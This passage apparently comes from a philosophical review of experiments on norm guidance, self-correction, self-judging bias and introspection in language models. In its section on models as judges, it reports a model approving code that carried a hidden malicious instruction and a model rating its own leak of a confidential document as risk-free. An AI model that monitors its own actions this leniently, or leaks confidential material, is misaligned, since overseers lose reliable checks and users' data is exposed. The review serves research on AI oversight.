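Other evidence suggests that this consistency is uneven. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models three simulated jobs, each ending in a choice between acting and not acting. They wrote five paraphrases of each situation at each of five levels of stakes. When only the wording changed, eight of the nine models changed their rate of acting by more than 50 percentage points on at least one job, and the largest change was 99 points. The study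 did not test people, so it does not show how the models' consistency compares with that of humans. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models are often inconsistent in judging logically related patterns of reasoning about norms.

An AI system might have perfect moral competence without being guided by moral norms. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which is the weakest of the relations that Broad distinguished. Julia Haas and colleagues use the term more strictly, to mean producing acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing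 patterns from its training data. The usual evaluations don't resolve this problem. According to a survey that *Position* (2026) cites, even evaluations that assess a model's justifications don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

Robustness distinguishes a committed citizen from an opportunist, but a calculator is robust too, since it gives the right total no matter who would profit from a wrong one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that software which monitors an agent and intercepts forbidden actions could play the part that motivation plays in people. Such software would make the agent reliable, but an agent can be reliable without being guided by norms. Boghossian's imaginary creature, for example, is always right about Fermat's Last Theorem but has no idea why.

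A better test would also check whether the behaviour stops when the reason for it no longer applies. In one of Libert and colleagues' tasks, a customer asks a financial firm's assistant about its data policies, and the assistant must either answer or link to the published policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the details almost every time, however sensitive the data, so its disposition to disclose was very robust. But in some runs it insisted on giving them even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online. If the point of disclosure is to inform the customer accurately, the model kept disclosing after the reason for it had gone.

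### Language games and accountability

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks tests of this kind are misdirected because norm guidance is not a capacity that a system could have by itself. The argument combines Wittgenstein's view that following a rule means taking part in a shared practice with Brandom's view that participants keep track of one another's commitments. Fenoglio claims that when a person talks to a language model, only the person keeps track of commitments and applies standards of correctness. On this view, only people answer for the consequences, and the model's output has no standing in the practice until somebody takes it up.

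It follows that a model's answer can be wrong without the model making a mistake, since it never committed itself to anything. Invented court cases cause trouble because readers expect evidence behind text that was only statistically likely. Greater capability makes this easier to forget but doesn't change it. Accurate self-reports wouldn't change it either, because a causal link between an internal state and a report doesn't make the report a commitment that others can challenge. Fenoglio acknowledges that no behavioural evidence could meet this standard, but leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place in the practice.

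The argument conflates accountability with guidance. Parents are responsible for what a small child breaks, yet a three-year-old who tells a puppet it is playing wrongly seems to be guided by the rules of the game. It is also unclear that only the person applies standards. A model can point out to a user that his figures commit him to 101, not 91, and can withdraw its own claim when he produces a receipt. Fenoglio would say these are only candidate moves until a person assesses them. But if nothing a system did could count as keeping track of commitments, we learn nothing about how models work from the claim that they don't do it. If an institution could give a machine this standing without altering the machine, the standing can't be what distinguishes a clerk who understands carrying in addition from a circuit that corrects digits.

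Reto Gubelmann has argued that training on human preferences brings models into norm-governed linguistic practice. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) disagrees, arguing that a participant must be able to give and ask for reasons, make commitments and bear responsibility. Preference training does resemble the upbringing Sellars described, since raters who know a norm reward the pattern it requires. The norm therefore helps explain what the model writes, but its influence passes through the raters, just as it passed through the teacher who gave the clerk his habit of carrying.

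### What each grade would require of a machine

Experiments can show whether a model conforms to a norm, corrects its errors in a task or criticises itself, but they can't establish which account of guidance is correct. Suppose a developer trains a model on the written principle that it must not claim to have checked a figure unless it has.

For conformity, the model's answers must match the principle, and go on matching it when irrelevant details change. Libert and colleagues offer four measures that researchers could adapt:

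- Stability: paraphrasing a situation does not change how often the model acts.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the rate of acting moves in only one direction, if it moves at all.
- Decisiveness: the model does not give opposite verdicts from one run to the next.
- Pareto viability: when everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the model chooses it.

Monotonicity, apart from a correction for chance, is the net change in the rate at which the model acts divided by the sum of the rises and falls in that rate. A model that acts in 20, 40, 30, 60 and 80 per cent of runs as the stakes increase has a net change of 60 points and rises and falls totalling 80 points, so it scores 0.75. Decisiveness at each level of stakes is 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of runs in which the model acts, so it is 0 when the model acts in half the runs and 1 when it acts in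 all or none of them.

Models sometimes conform to norms very reliably. In a separate test by Libert and colleagues, three models virtually never engaged in insider trading in 300 runs at each of 11 randomness settings. This result is compatible with almost any mechanism, including recognition of a familiar test scenario.

Task correction requires the model to repair a breach because it is a breach. The model should revise drafts that claim a check that never took place and leave sound drafts alone, without being told which are which. It should also do this in cases unlike those in its training, and should not object when a novelist asks for a character who lies about checking the accounts. Researchers would look inside the network for a state that tracks whether a draft breaks the principle, rather than whether it contains the word "checked". If suppressing the state stopped the repairs,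 and inducing it made the model "repair" sound drafts, that would be evidence that the state helps cause the correction.

The calculator's second circuit would pass a simple version of this test, since disabling it stops the corrections. A model would show something closer to the clerk's understanding if the same state also affected how it judges another writer's draft, explains what is wrong with it and works out which later figures are now in doubt. Critics of the reflection requirement could reasonably take that as evidence of norm guidance, but its defenders would still ask whether the model can question how it works.

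Self-criticism requires the model to judge how it works and to change how it works as a result. It might read its records of past tasks, find that on long tasks it tends to report checks it didn't do, and start checking each figure as it goes. It would not need introspection, since other people could read the same records. In most language models the weights stay fixed during use, so the judgement can affect later work only through further training or through text that the model reads again, such as a file of notes.

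Researchers can therefore test whether the verdict makes a difference by deleting it or replacing it with the opposite one. If the model changes its method anyway, the verdict had no effect, as Skinner believed of all such verdicts. Researchers could also tell the model that the records belong to another system. If it changed its method just as much, it might only be learning from bad examples, without thinking of the conduct as its own.

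Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest, as a first pass, that a system could revise its conception of the good by amending a description of its values, but a model might rewrite the description and carry on as before. Its conduct must also change, and the change must depend on the grounds for the criticism. Suppose researchers show the model that another program had checked every figure for it. A model that was criticising itself should withdraw the criticism, whereas the calculator's third circuit, which only counts mismatches, would stay on its slower method whatever had caused them.

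## Experiments on AI systems that revise their own answers

Most experiments on self-criticism in language models test self-correction, a system's revision of its own output. A model answers a question, reviews its answer and gives a final one, and researchers count how often the final answer is better than the first. Revising an answer is simpler than changing the method used to reach it. It is closer to the correcting clerk crossing out a wrong digit than to the questioning clerk changing how she adds.

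### Who finds the mistake

In some of these experiments, the model receives outside feedback, such as a failed test of a program it wrote or a message from the researchers that its answer is wrong. In others, the researchers only ask it to check its work. In a third group, the model reviews its work within its chain of thought without being asked.

A model given outside feedback is usually told that its answer falls short, so it doesn't have to judge this for itself. It only has to give a different answer, and on a multiple-choice question it can do that by guessing. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told five models which of their answers to a mathematical test were right and which were wrong. Each question had four options, so after a wrong answer, guessing among the other three would have been right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41 per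 cent of its wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37 per cent and GPT-4o 33 per cent, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17 per cent. All five still scored higher with this feedback than without it, partly because they almost always kept an answer when told that it was right.

Self-criticism requires the model to make the judgement itself. The questioning clerk also relied on evidence, but nobody told her what her crossed-out totals showed. A model's ability to find fault with its work unaided is tested only when it revises without being asked, or when it is asked to revise and given nothing more. Even these tests mostly measure how it judges its answers, not how it judges its method of reaching them.

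A request alone can also lead a model to change its answer. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested five wordings of the request on 11 models, using yes/no questions about short passages. Average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with the most neutral wording, and the more forceful instructions to switch answers changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

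### The arithmetic of revision

Suppose that a model gets a share p of its answers right at first. When it goes over them, it spoils a share a of the right answers and repairs a share b of the wrong ones. Its final accuracy is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

If p = 0.80, a = 0.06 and b = 0.20, accuracy after revision is 0.752 + 0.040 = 0.792. In a thousand questions, the model starts with 800 right answers, changes 48 of them to wrong answers and corrects 40 of the 200 wrong ones. It ends with 792 right answers, eight fewer than if it had revised nothing, even though it corrected a fifth of its errors.

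Revision improves accuracy only if b is greater than a × p/(1 − p). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this condition quickly becomes harder to meet as the first answers improve. The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 for a model that starts at 75 per cent and 19 for one that starts at 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will become less accurate even if it repairs every error. But with the example's values of a and b, a model that started at 50 per cent would rise to 57 per cent.

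Zhang reports that Phi-4-reasoning-plus correctly answered 1,220 of 1,319 school word problems from a standard set called GSM8K. When it revised its answers, it corrected 27 of its 99 errors but also changed 31 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 1,216 correct. The model reached its limit on reasoning length in about half of its first attempts and over 40 per cent of its revisions, so it might have done better with a higher limit.

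A change in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model can recognise its errors. A model that got 30 per cent of a set of yes/no questions right and then reversed every answer would rise to 70 per cent without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Better evidence that a model can recognise its errors is that it changes wrong answers more often than right ones. On the mathematical test, Tao and colleagues' five models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Even this is ambiguous, because a model tends to be less certain of its wrong answers, and an uncertain model will often give a different answer if it starts again from scratch.

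### Early failures and training to revise

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without outside feedback. They found that some earlier reports of success had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so no right answer could be changed to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent. Without it, GPT-3.5 fell to 75.1 per cent after one round of revision, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent on a sample of 200 problems. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to check its answer pushed it towards one of them.

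They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. The totals alone don't quite establish this. GPT-4's number of right answers fell by eight out of 200, and Reitich notes that this could have happened whether it fixed none of its nine errors or all nine. However many it fixed, it changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones, so it could not reliably tell when to leave an answer alone.

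Huang and colleagues also showed that generating several answers can improve accuracy without any criticism. Three copies of a model that criticised one another's answers over two rounds scored 83.0 per cent on GSM8K. Sampling nine separate answers and taking the most common one, which used the same number of responses, scored 88.2 per cent.

Researchers then tried to train models to revise. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got 52.6 per cent of a set of competition-style mathematics problems right at first and 41.4 per cent after revision. It had changed 30 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 10 per cent of its wrong ones. Training it to imitate examples of successful revision did not help much. Rewarding it for a correct second answer did not help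 much either, because a model can earn that reward by getting the first answer right and then changing nothing.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards correct second answers while keeping the first answers close to what the original model would have written, so the model can increase its reward only by revising. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the change in correctness, which is positive when a wrong answer becomes right and negative when a right answer becomes wrong. After this training, the model scored 60.0 per cent at first and 64.4 per cent after revision. The share of wrong answers it corrected rose only to 14.5 per cent, but the share of right answers it made wrong fell to about 2 per cent, so most of what it learned about revision was to leave right answers unchanged.

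In a parallel experiment on programming, the researchers trained a model on wrong programs paired with correct ones. It became almost as good as the SCoRe model at repairing programs written by another model. But when it revised its own programs, its success rate fell from 56.1 to 54.3 per cent, while the SCoRe model's rose from 52.4 to 64.6 per cent. A model that can repair another model's mistakes evidently does not always repair its own as well, perhaps because the mistakes are different.

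The SCoRe model can correct its wrong answers without being told which ones are wrong, and it mostly leaves correct answers unchanged. The calculator's correcting circuit does this too, but only by repeating a fixed calculation, whereas the model does it on problems it has not seen. The scores don't show whether the model changes an answer because the answer is wrong or because it resembles answers that lost reward in training.

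### What newer models gain from a request to check

Results from 2026 are more favourable than the title of Huang and colleagues' paper suggests, though they vary widely by task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks including BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and logic puzzles in which a model must choose values that make a long formula true. The gains were largest on the logic puzzles, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Zhang tested 29 openly available models on three sets of questions. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation.

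The published counts are enough to calculate a and b for some of these models. The table shows these values next to the SCoRe results.

| Model and task | Study | Accuracy before and after | Right answers spoiled (a) | Wrong answers repaired (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | Kumar and colleagues | 52.6% → 41.4% | 30% | 10% |
| The same model after SCoRe | Kumar and colleagues | 60.0% → 64.4% | 2% | 15% |
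| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% → 43.0% | 19% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | Stav and colleagues | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | Stav and colleagues | 35.0% → 34.5% | 38% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH open questions | Stav and colleagues | 80.9% → 82.3% | 0.5% | 9% |

The two rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 show how much the effect of revision depends on the task. On the logic puzzles it corrected three-quarters of its errors without spoiling any right answers, but on the multiple-choice problems it spoiled more than a third of its right answers. In a word game with no single right answer, it replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns and scored worse. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy the BBEH tasks were to verify, and revision tended to help more on the tasks rated easier to verify. This is what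 one would expect if Blanshard was right that criticism is the application of standards. A model can find faults in its draft when it has an explicit standard to apply, but may find faults that aren't there when it has only been asked whether it is sure.

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with sampling several answers and voting, so some of the gains could come from making a second attempt rather than from criticizing the first.

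Tao and colleagues had people and five models review their own earlier answers. On the mathematical test, the people improved from 83.0 to 88.0 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 went from 94.8 to 95.3 per cent, and the other four models got slightly worse. When the task was to guess the rating that went with a film review, the people improved and all five models got worse. But the instructions presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked whether the reader agreed, without telling the people or the models that the answer was their own. A more neutral instruction reduced the models' losses on the film reviews.

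Tao and colleagues explain the models' failure by arguing that revision can't reduce uncertainty about the right answer without new information. This argument is too strong, because it would also rule out improvements that do occur. A clerk who adds a column of figures again has no new information, but he may still catch a mistake, because the figures already determined the total and he had only failed to work it out. The people in the experiment also improved without new information, as did the models that solved Stav and colleagues' logic puzzles. Further thought can help any reasoner that has not already drawn every conclusion from the information it has.

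Stronger models may gain less from revising their answers. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 repaired 68 per cent of its errors over three rounds and a Claude model 61 per cent, while a stronger DeepSeek model repaired 20 per cent. Calculation slips made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors but 22 per cent of DeepSeek's, which more often came from setting up the problem wrongly. If this pattern holds generally, stronger models have fewer errors to repair, and those errors are harder to find.

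Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the newest models in these studies, went from 97 to 100 per cent on the logic puzzles and gained less than two points on BBEH. It changed very few right answers to wrong ones, so it seems better than GPT-4 at leaving right answers alone. Tao and colleagues found no comparable improvement in GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2. None of these studies tested the stronger models that developers have released since.

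### Revision that nobody asked for

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, often check an answer before giving it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how much this checking helps. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems, and marked every point at which the model had reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

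More than 90 per cent of the reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17 and 48 per cent of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, although hard problems need more checking.

A check that changes nothing can still be a real check, since a clerk who adds well will mostly confirm his totals. Kang and colleagues' method also misses any error that a model corrects before it reaches an answer. It would not have counted the correcting clerk's repair, because he crossed out the wrong digit before he had a total. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied such repairs by planting errors in the middle of chains of thought.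 A range of openly available models, including some with no special training in long reasoning, recovered from these errors, sometimes by pointing out the error and sometimes by continuing with the right figure without comment.

Kang and colleagues found that checking answers helps more in training than in use. They trained two smaller models on chains of thought cut off after one to six candidate answers. Models trained on the longest chains scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but nearly all of the difference came from better first answers. Training on longer chains apparently improved the models' problem solving but hardly improved their ability to correct themselves.

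### The same error in one's own work and in a user's

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may be unable to detect the error, or it may be able to but fail to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these cases by placing the same wrong answer or faulty reasoning either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished reply. If a model corrects the error only when it comes from the user, it must have had the knowledge it needed.

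Tsui's simplest example is the false statement that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected this error when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it. Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot", which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's accuracy on errors in its own reply to its accuracy on the same errors in a user's message. A model that corrected 60 per cent of users' errors and 30 per cent of its own would have a blind spot of 50 per cent.

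The tests ranged from trivial questions to faulty solutions of difficult mathematics problems. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent. Reasoning models had small blind spots or none. On the school word problems, one of them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, did slightly better on errors in its own reply than on errors in the user's message.

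Tsui traces the difference to training. The ordinary examples that teach models to answer questions contain almost no corrections, because people prefer to write and read polished answers, while the examples used for reasoning models contain many. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 texts that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89 per cent without further training. However, every test item contained an error, so the tests did not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

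These results bear on the capacity version of the reflection requirement. The models without reasoning training behave rather like the clerk who could find mistakes in a colleague's sums but not in his own, a case that seemed hard to describe. But the effect of "Wait" suggests that they have the ability and don't use it, in which case they would fare better under the capacity version than their record suggests. Opponents can reply that someone else has to add the word, so the ability gives a model little control over what it does.

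The experiment also has limits as a test of self-criticism. The errors in the model's reply were inserted and made to look like its own. Some of the difference may come from the error's position rather than its apparent author, since the model is continuing its own text in one case and starting a reply in the other, and Tsui accepts that the design can't separate these. When errors that the models had really made and left uncorrected appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have been unable to detect the rest, or may have missed them for some other reason.

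### Judging a draft by a written principle

The experiments so far concern right and wrong answers. Developers also use self-criticism to train models in how to behave. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). It begins with a model that tries to be helpful even when a request is harmful, and a list of written principles, the "constitution". The first stage goes as follows:

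1. The developers give the model a request meant to draw out a harmful answer, and the model writes a draft.
2. They pick a principle at random and ask the model to explain how the draft goes against it.
3. They ask the model to rewrite the draft so that the fault disappears.
4. They repeat the critique and the rewriting several times, with other principles.
5. They train a model on the requests and the final versions, leaving out the drafts and critiques.

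In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which answer in each pair better fits a principle. The developers train a reward model on these judgements, then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model to think about written policies before it answers. They first gave a model the relevant policy with each request, and it wrote a chain of thought applying the policy, followed by an answer. Another model, which also had the policy, filtered out poor examples. They then removed the policy from the requests and trained on the remaining examples, so that the model learned to recall the policy itself. In a final stage, they rewarded the model when a judge with access to the policy approved its answers. They hid the chain of thought from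 the judge at this stage because they didn't want to train the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

Whether the critique in Constitutional AI is self-criticism in Blanshard's sense depends on how much standing back requires. The model applies a standard to a draft and finds fault with it, which is criticism as he defined it, and the draft is the model's own work. But the procedure does not depend on who wrote the draft. The developers could replace it with one from another model, and the request, the principle and the instructions would still make sense. If the critique came out the same, the model would have judged a text that happened to be its own, like the questioning clerk with the unsigned page before she recognised her handwriting.

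The critique eventually changes how a model behaves, but through the developers, who choose the principle, collect the revised drafts and run the training. They could have trained the model on another writer's revisions in the same way. Bai and colleagues also found that large models produced drafts that were about as harmless when asked to revise without a critique, which makes the critique's role more doubtful. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revisions were usually improvements. The revisions must have depended on some grasp of what was wrong with the drafts, but apparently not on the written critiques.

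Deliberative alignment ties the principle more closely to the conduct, since the same system recalls the policy, applies it to the request and answers. This resembles Broad's member of a charitable society, who finds that a stranger's case falls under a rule he accepts. However, the model is mainly judging the request, which it could do without thinking about itself. Writing out the policy also isn't enough to follow it, as Carroll's Tortoise showed. Testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects what determines its answer requires other experiments.

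Neither method has the model assess the principle. Blanshard thought that governing impulses competently included being able to suspend a rule for the sake of a greater good. That is a demanding standard for self-criticism, and even the questioning clerk never doubts arithmetic. But she does question a method she has been using, which a model that revises successive drafts under instructions has not yet done. These training procedures suggest that the model corrects its work as the correcting clerk does, but under supervision.

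### Models as judges of their own work

Developers increasingly use language models to grade answers, review code and approve actions, and the judge is often the same model that produced the work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of models to favour their own responses when they serve as judges. According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), earlier research found the bias in many popular models, and found it was stronger in those that were better at recognising their own writing. The bias also grew when a model repeatedly refined its own work. Not all models favour their own answers, however. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings on one set of questions, and found that the self-ratings ranged from 38 per cent lower to 90 per cent higher.

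A model may prefer its own answers because they are better than those of the other models in the comparison. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Self-Attribution Bias* by keeping the work the same and changing only how it was presented to the model judging it. In one condition, the model rated a piece of code or an action that appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other, it rated the work immediately after producing it or in a later turn of the same conversation. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

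The models often rated the same work as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that implemented a malicious instruction hidden in the files when the code appeared as its own. In a simulated office, a Claude Opus 4 model sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

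On programming tasks, the bias raised the ratings of faulty code more than those of sound code, so the model became worse at telling them apart. When it rated code in a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working program would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one about 99 per cent of the time. When it rated its code in the same reply, this fell to 89 per cent. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

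Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself. The bias appeared when the work was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had produced the work. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own work in some way. This recognition does not seem to be the thought that Burge has in mind, because that thought would give the model an immediate reason to correct a fault, whereas this recognition makes the model more lenient. A statement of authorship also ought to prompt Burge's thought if anything does, but it had little effect.

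Anyone who uses a system as its own monitor should therefore test it on actions it has just taken. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by other models or people, but Khullar and colleagues found much less bias on these, so a monitor can pass the test and still miss its own mistakes in use. Moving each action to a fresh conversation before asking for a verdict should help. Asking a different model may also help, but a second model can also lower accuracy. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems from a weaker model, Mistral, Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent. When Mistral received Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent.

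Using a fresh conversation is a sensible precaution, but it makes self-monitoring more like checking a stranger's work. The model judges best when nothing marks the action as its own, and another part of the system has to apply the verdict to the model's conduct, for instance by blocking the action. An office can similarly have clerks check unsigned pages and return each page to its writer, but a clerk who gets her page back can see that the faults are hers and change how she works. When the system blocks a model's action, the model may never receive the verdict. Even if it does, the experiments on revision don't show that it will change anything except its current answer.

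## Experiments on whether AI systems' self-reports are accurate

A model needs information about how it works if it is to criticise its methods as well as what it has written. The questioning clerk got this information from a week of crossed-out totals. Language models will readily explain how they reached a total, how sure they are of it and what they tend to get wrong. A model could use these reports as the clerk used her crossed-out totals if they are accurate, but if they are confabulations, it would be trying to correct a method it does not use.

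### Accurate reports that are not introspection

A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. It may say that it is a transformer, the usual kind of network behind language models, only because its developers trained it to, as Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model can also learn about itself by reading the conversation. If it has been answering requests it normally refuses, it may correctly conclude that the user has jailbroken it, but anyone else who read the conversation could conclude the same.

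Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan propose a looser definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025): a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the description. They don't count a model's account of how it wrote fiction or verse as introspection. Their minimal example of introspection is a model that correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each fragment of text. The setting helped cause the report, but any reader could have made the same inference from the model's text.

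Such knowledge can still be useful, as the clerk's crossed-out totals were despite being just as public, but it gives a model no advantage over its supervisor. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adopts a stricter criterion from Song and colleagues, under which a model must report on itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation.

A model may give a false report even if it has access to its own states. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) divides self-reporting into five steps: the researcher words a question, the model interprets it, the model draws on information about itself, the model puts the result into words, and the researcher turns those words into a prediction. Only the third step is introspection, and a failure at any of the others could produce the same wrong prediction.

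### Whether a model predicts itself best

A test of privileged access checks whether someone has information about himself that outsiders lack. Suppose two equally able clerks study the same pages of the first clerk's work and then predict what he will write on new ones. If the first clerk predicts better, he must be using something that is not in the pages.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, applied the test to language models. They gave a model a prompt, such as the start of a sentence to complete, and recorded what it wrote. In a separate conversation, they asked the model about a property of the response it would give to that prompt, such as its second character or whether it was an even number. The model had to answer without a chain of thought. At first, models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. The researchers then trained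 each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on new kinds of prompt.

Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples did not close the gap, since its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent. For GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was less than one percentage point.

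Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on another model's answers, without giving it any new questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4 per cent against 21.7 per cent), whereas a memorised self-description would still have matched the old behaviour.

These results are good evidence that the models used more than the record of their behaviour, but weaker evidence that they knew how they worked. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself by computing what it would have written and then reading off the second character. Similarly, a clerk could predict the last digit of his total by adding the column in his head. He would predict it better than a colleague who had only studied his past work, because he would make his usual mistakes, but he would learn nothing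 about how he adds. Simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

The advantage disappeared when the question was whether the model would change its answer in response to a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent. This question matters more for self-criticism because changing an answer in this way is a fault that one might want the model to correct.

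Song and colleagues raise the further objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that a model may predict itself better than a very different model does simply because models are good at predicting similar models. They asked models with no training in self-prediction about grammar and likely next words, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to other models.

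This is a severe test because near-identical models differ only slightly, so their reports have only small differences to reflect. It also doesn't show whether training can produce an ability that untrained models lack. Even if Binder and colleagues' models have such an ability, they had no use for it in the experiment, because they made each prediction in one conversation and the behavior it concerned was tested in another.

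### Reporting how much each consideration counts

Knowing why one chose something is closer to what self-criticism needs than knowing what one would choose. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom faced a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each feature of the options, and the character preferred the option with the higher weighted total. If Macbeth's weights were +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, he would take a small flat with high ceilings over a large one with low ceilings. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

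The researchers then used new choices to estimate how much importance a model gave each feature, and asked the model in separate conversations how much it gave. The correlation between the estimates and the model's reports, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For reports from the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Because the preferences were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense. They also could not have inferred them from choices in the same conversation, because there were none.

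Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlation for reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80, from Morris and colleagues' study of multi-attribute choices.

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. The training that gave a model its preferences might also have taught it to describe them correctly, as a child raised among careful people may both become careful and learn to call herself careful. Its reports would then be accurate without depending on the state that produces each choice. Researchers could distinguish this from introspection by altering the preferences inside the network and checking whether the reports changed too. A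 separate experiment would have to test whether a model that reported giving ceiling height too much importance, by a standard it accepted, would then give it less.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey tested whether reports depend on internal states by changing those states directly. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find a pattern that represents bread, for example, Lindsey recorded the activations when a model was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this pattern to the activations during a different conversation strengthens the model's representation of bread, even though the text doesn't mention bread.

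Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" in this way and asked what they detected. A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it noticed something before it had mentioned the concept, and then named the concept. A model that had already used the word could have inferred the injection from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, none of the models in public use claimed to detect anything. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

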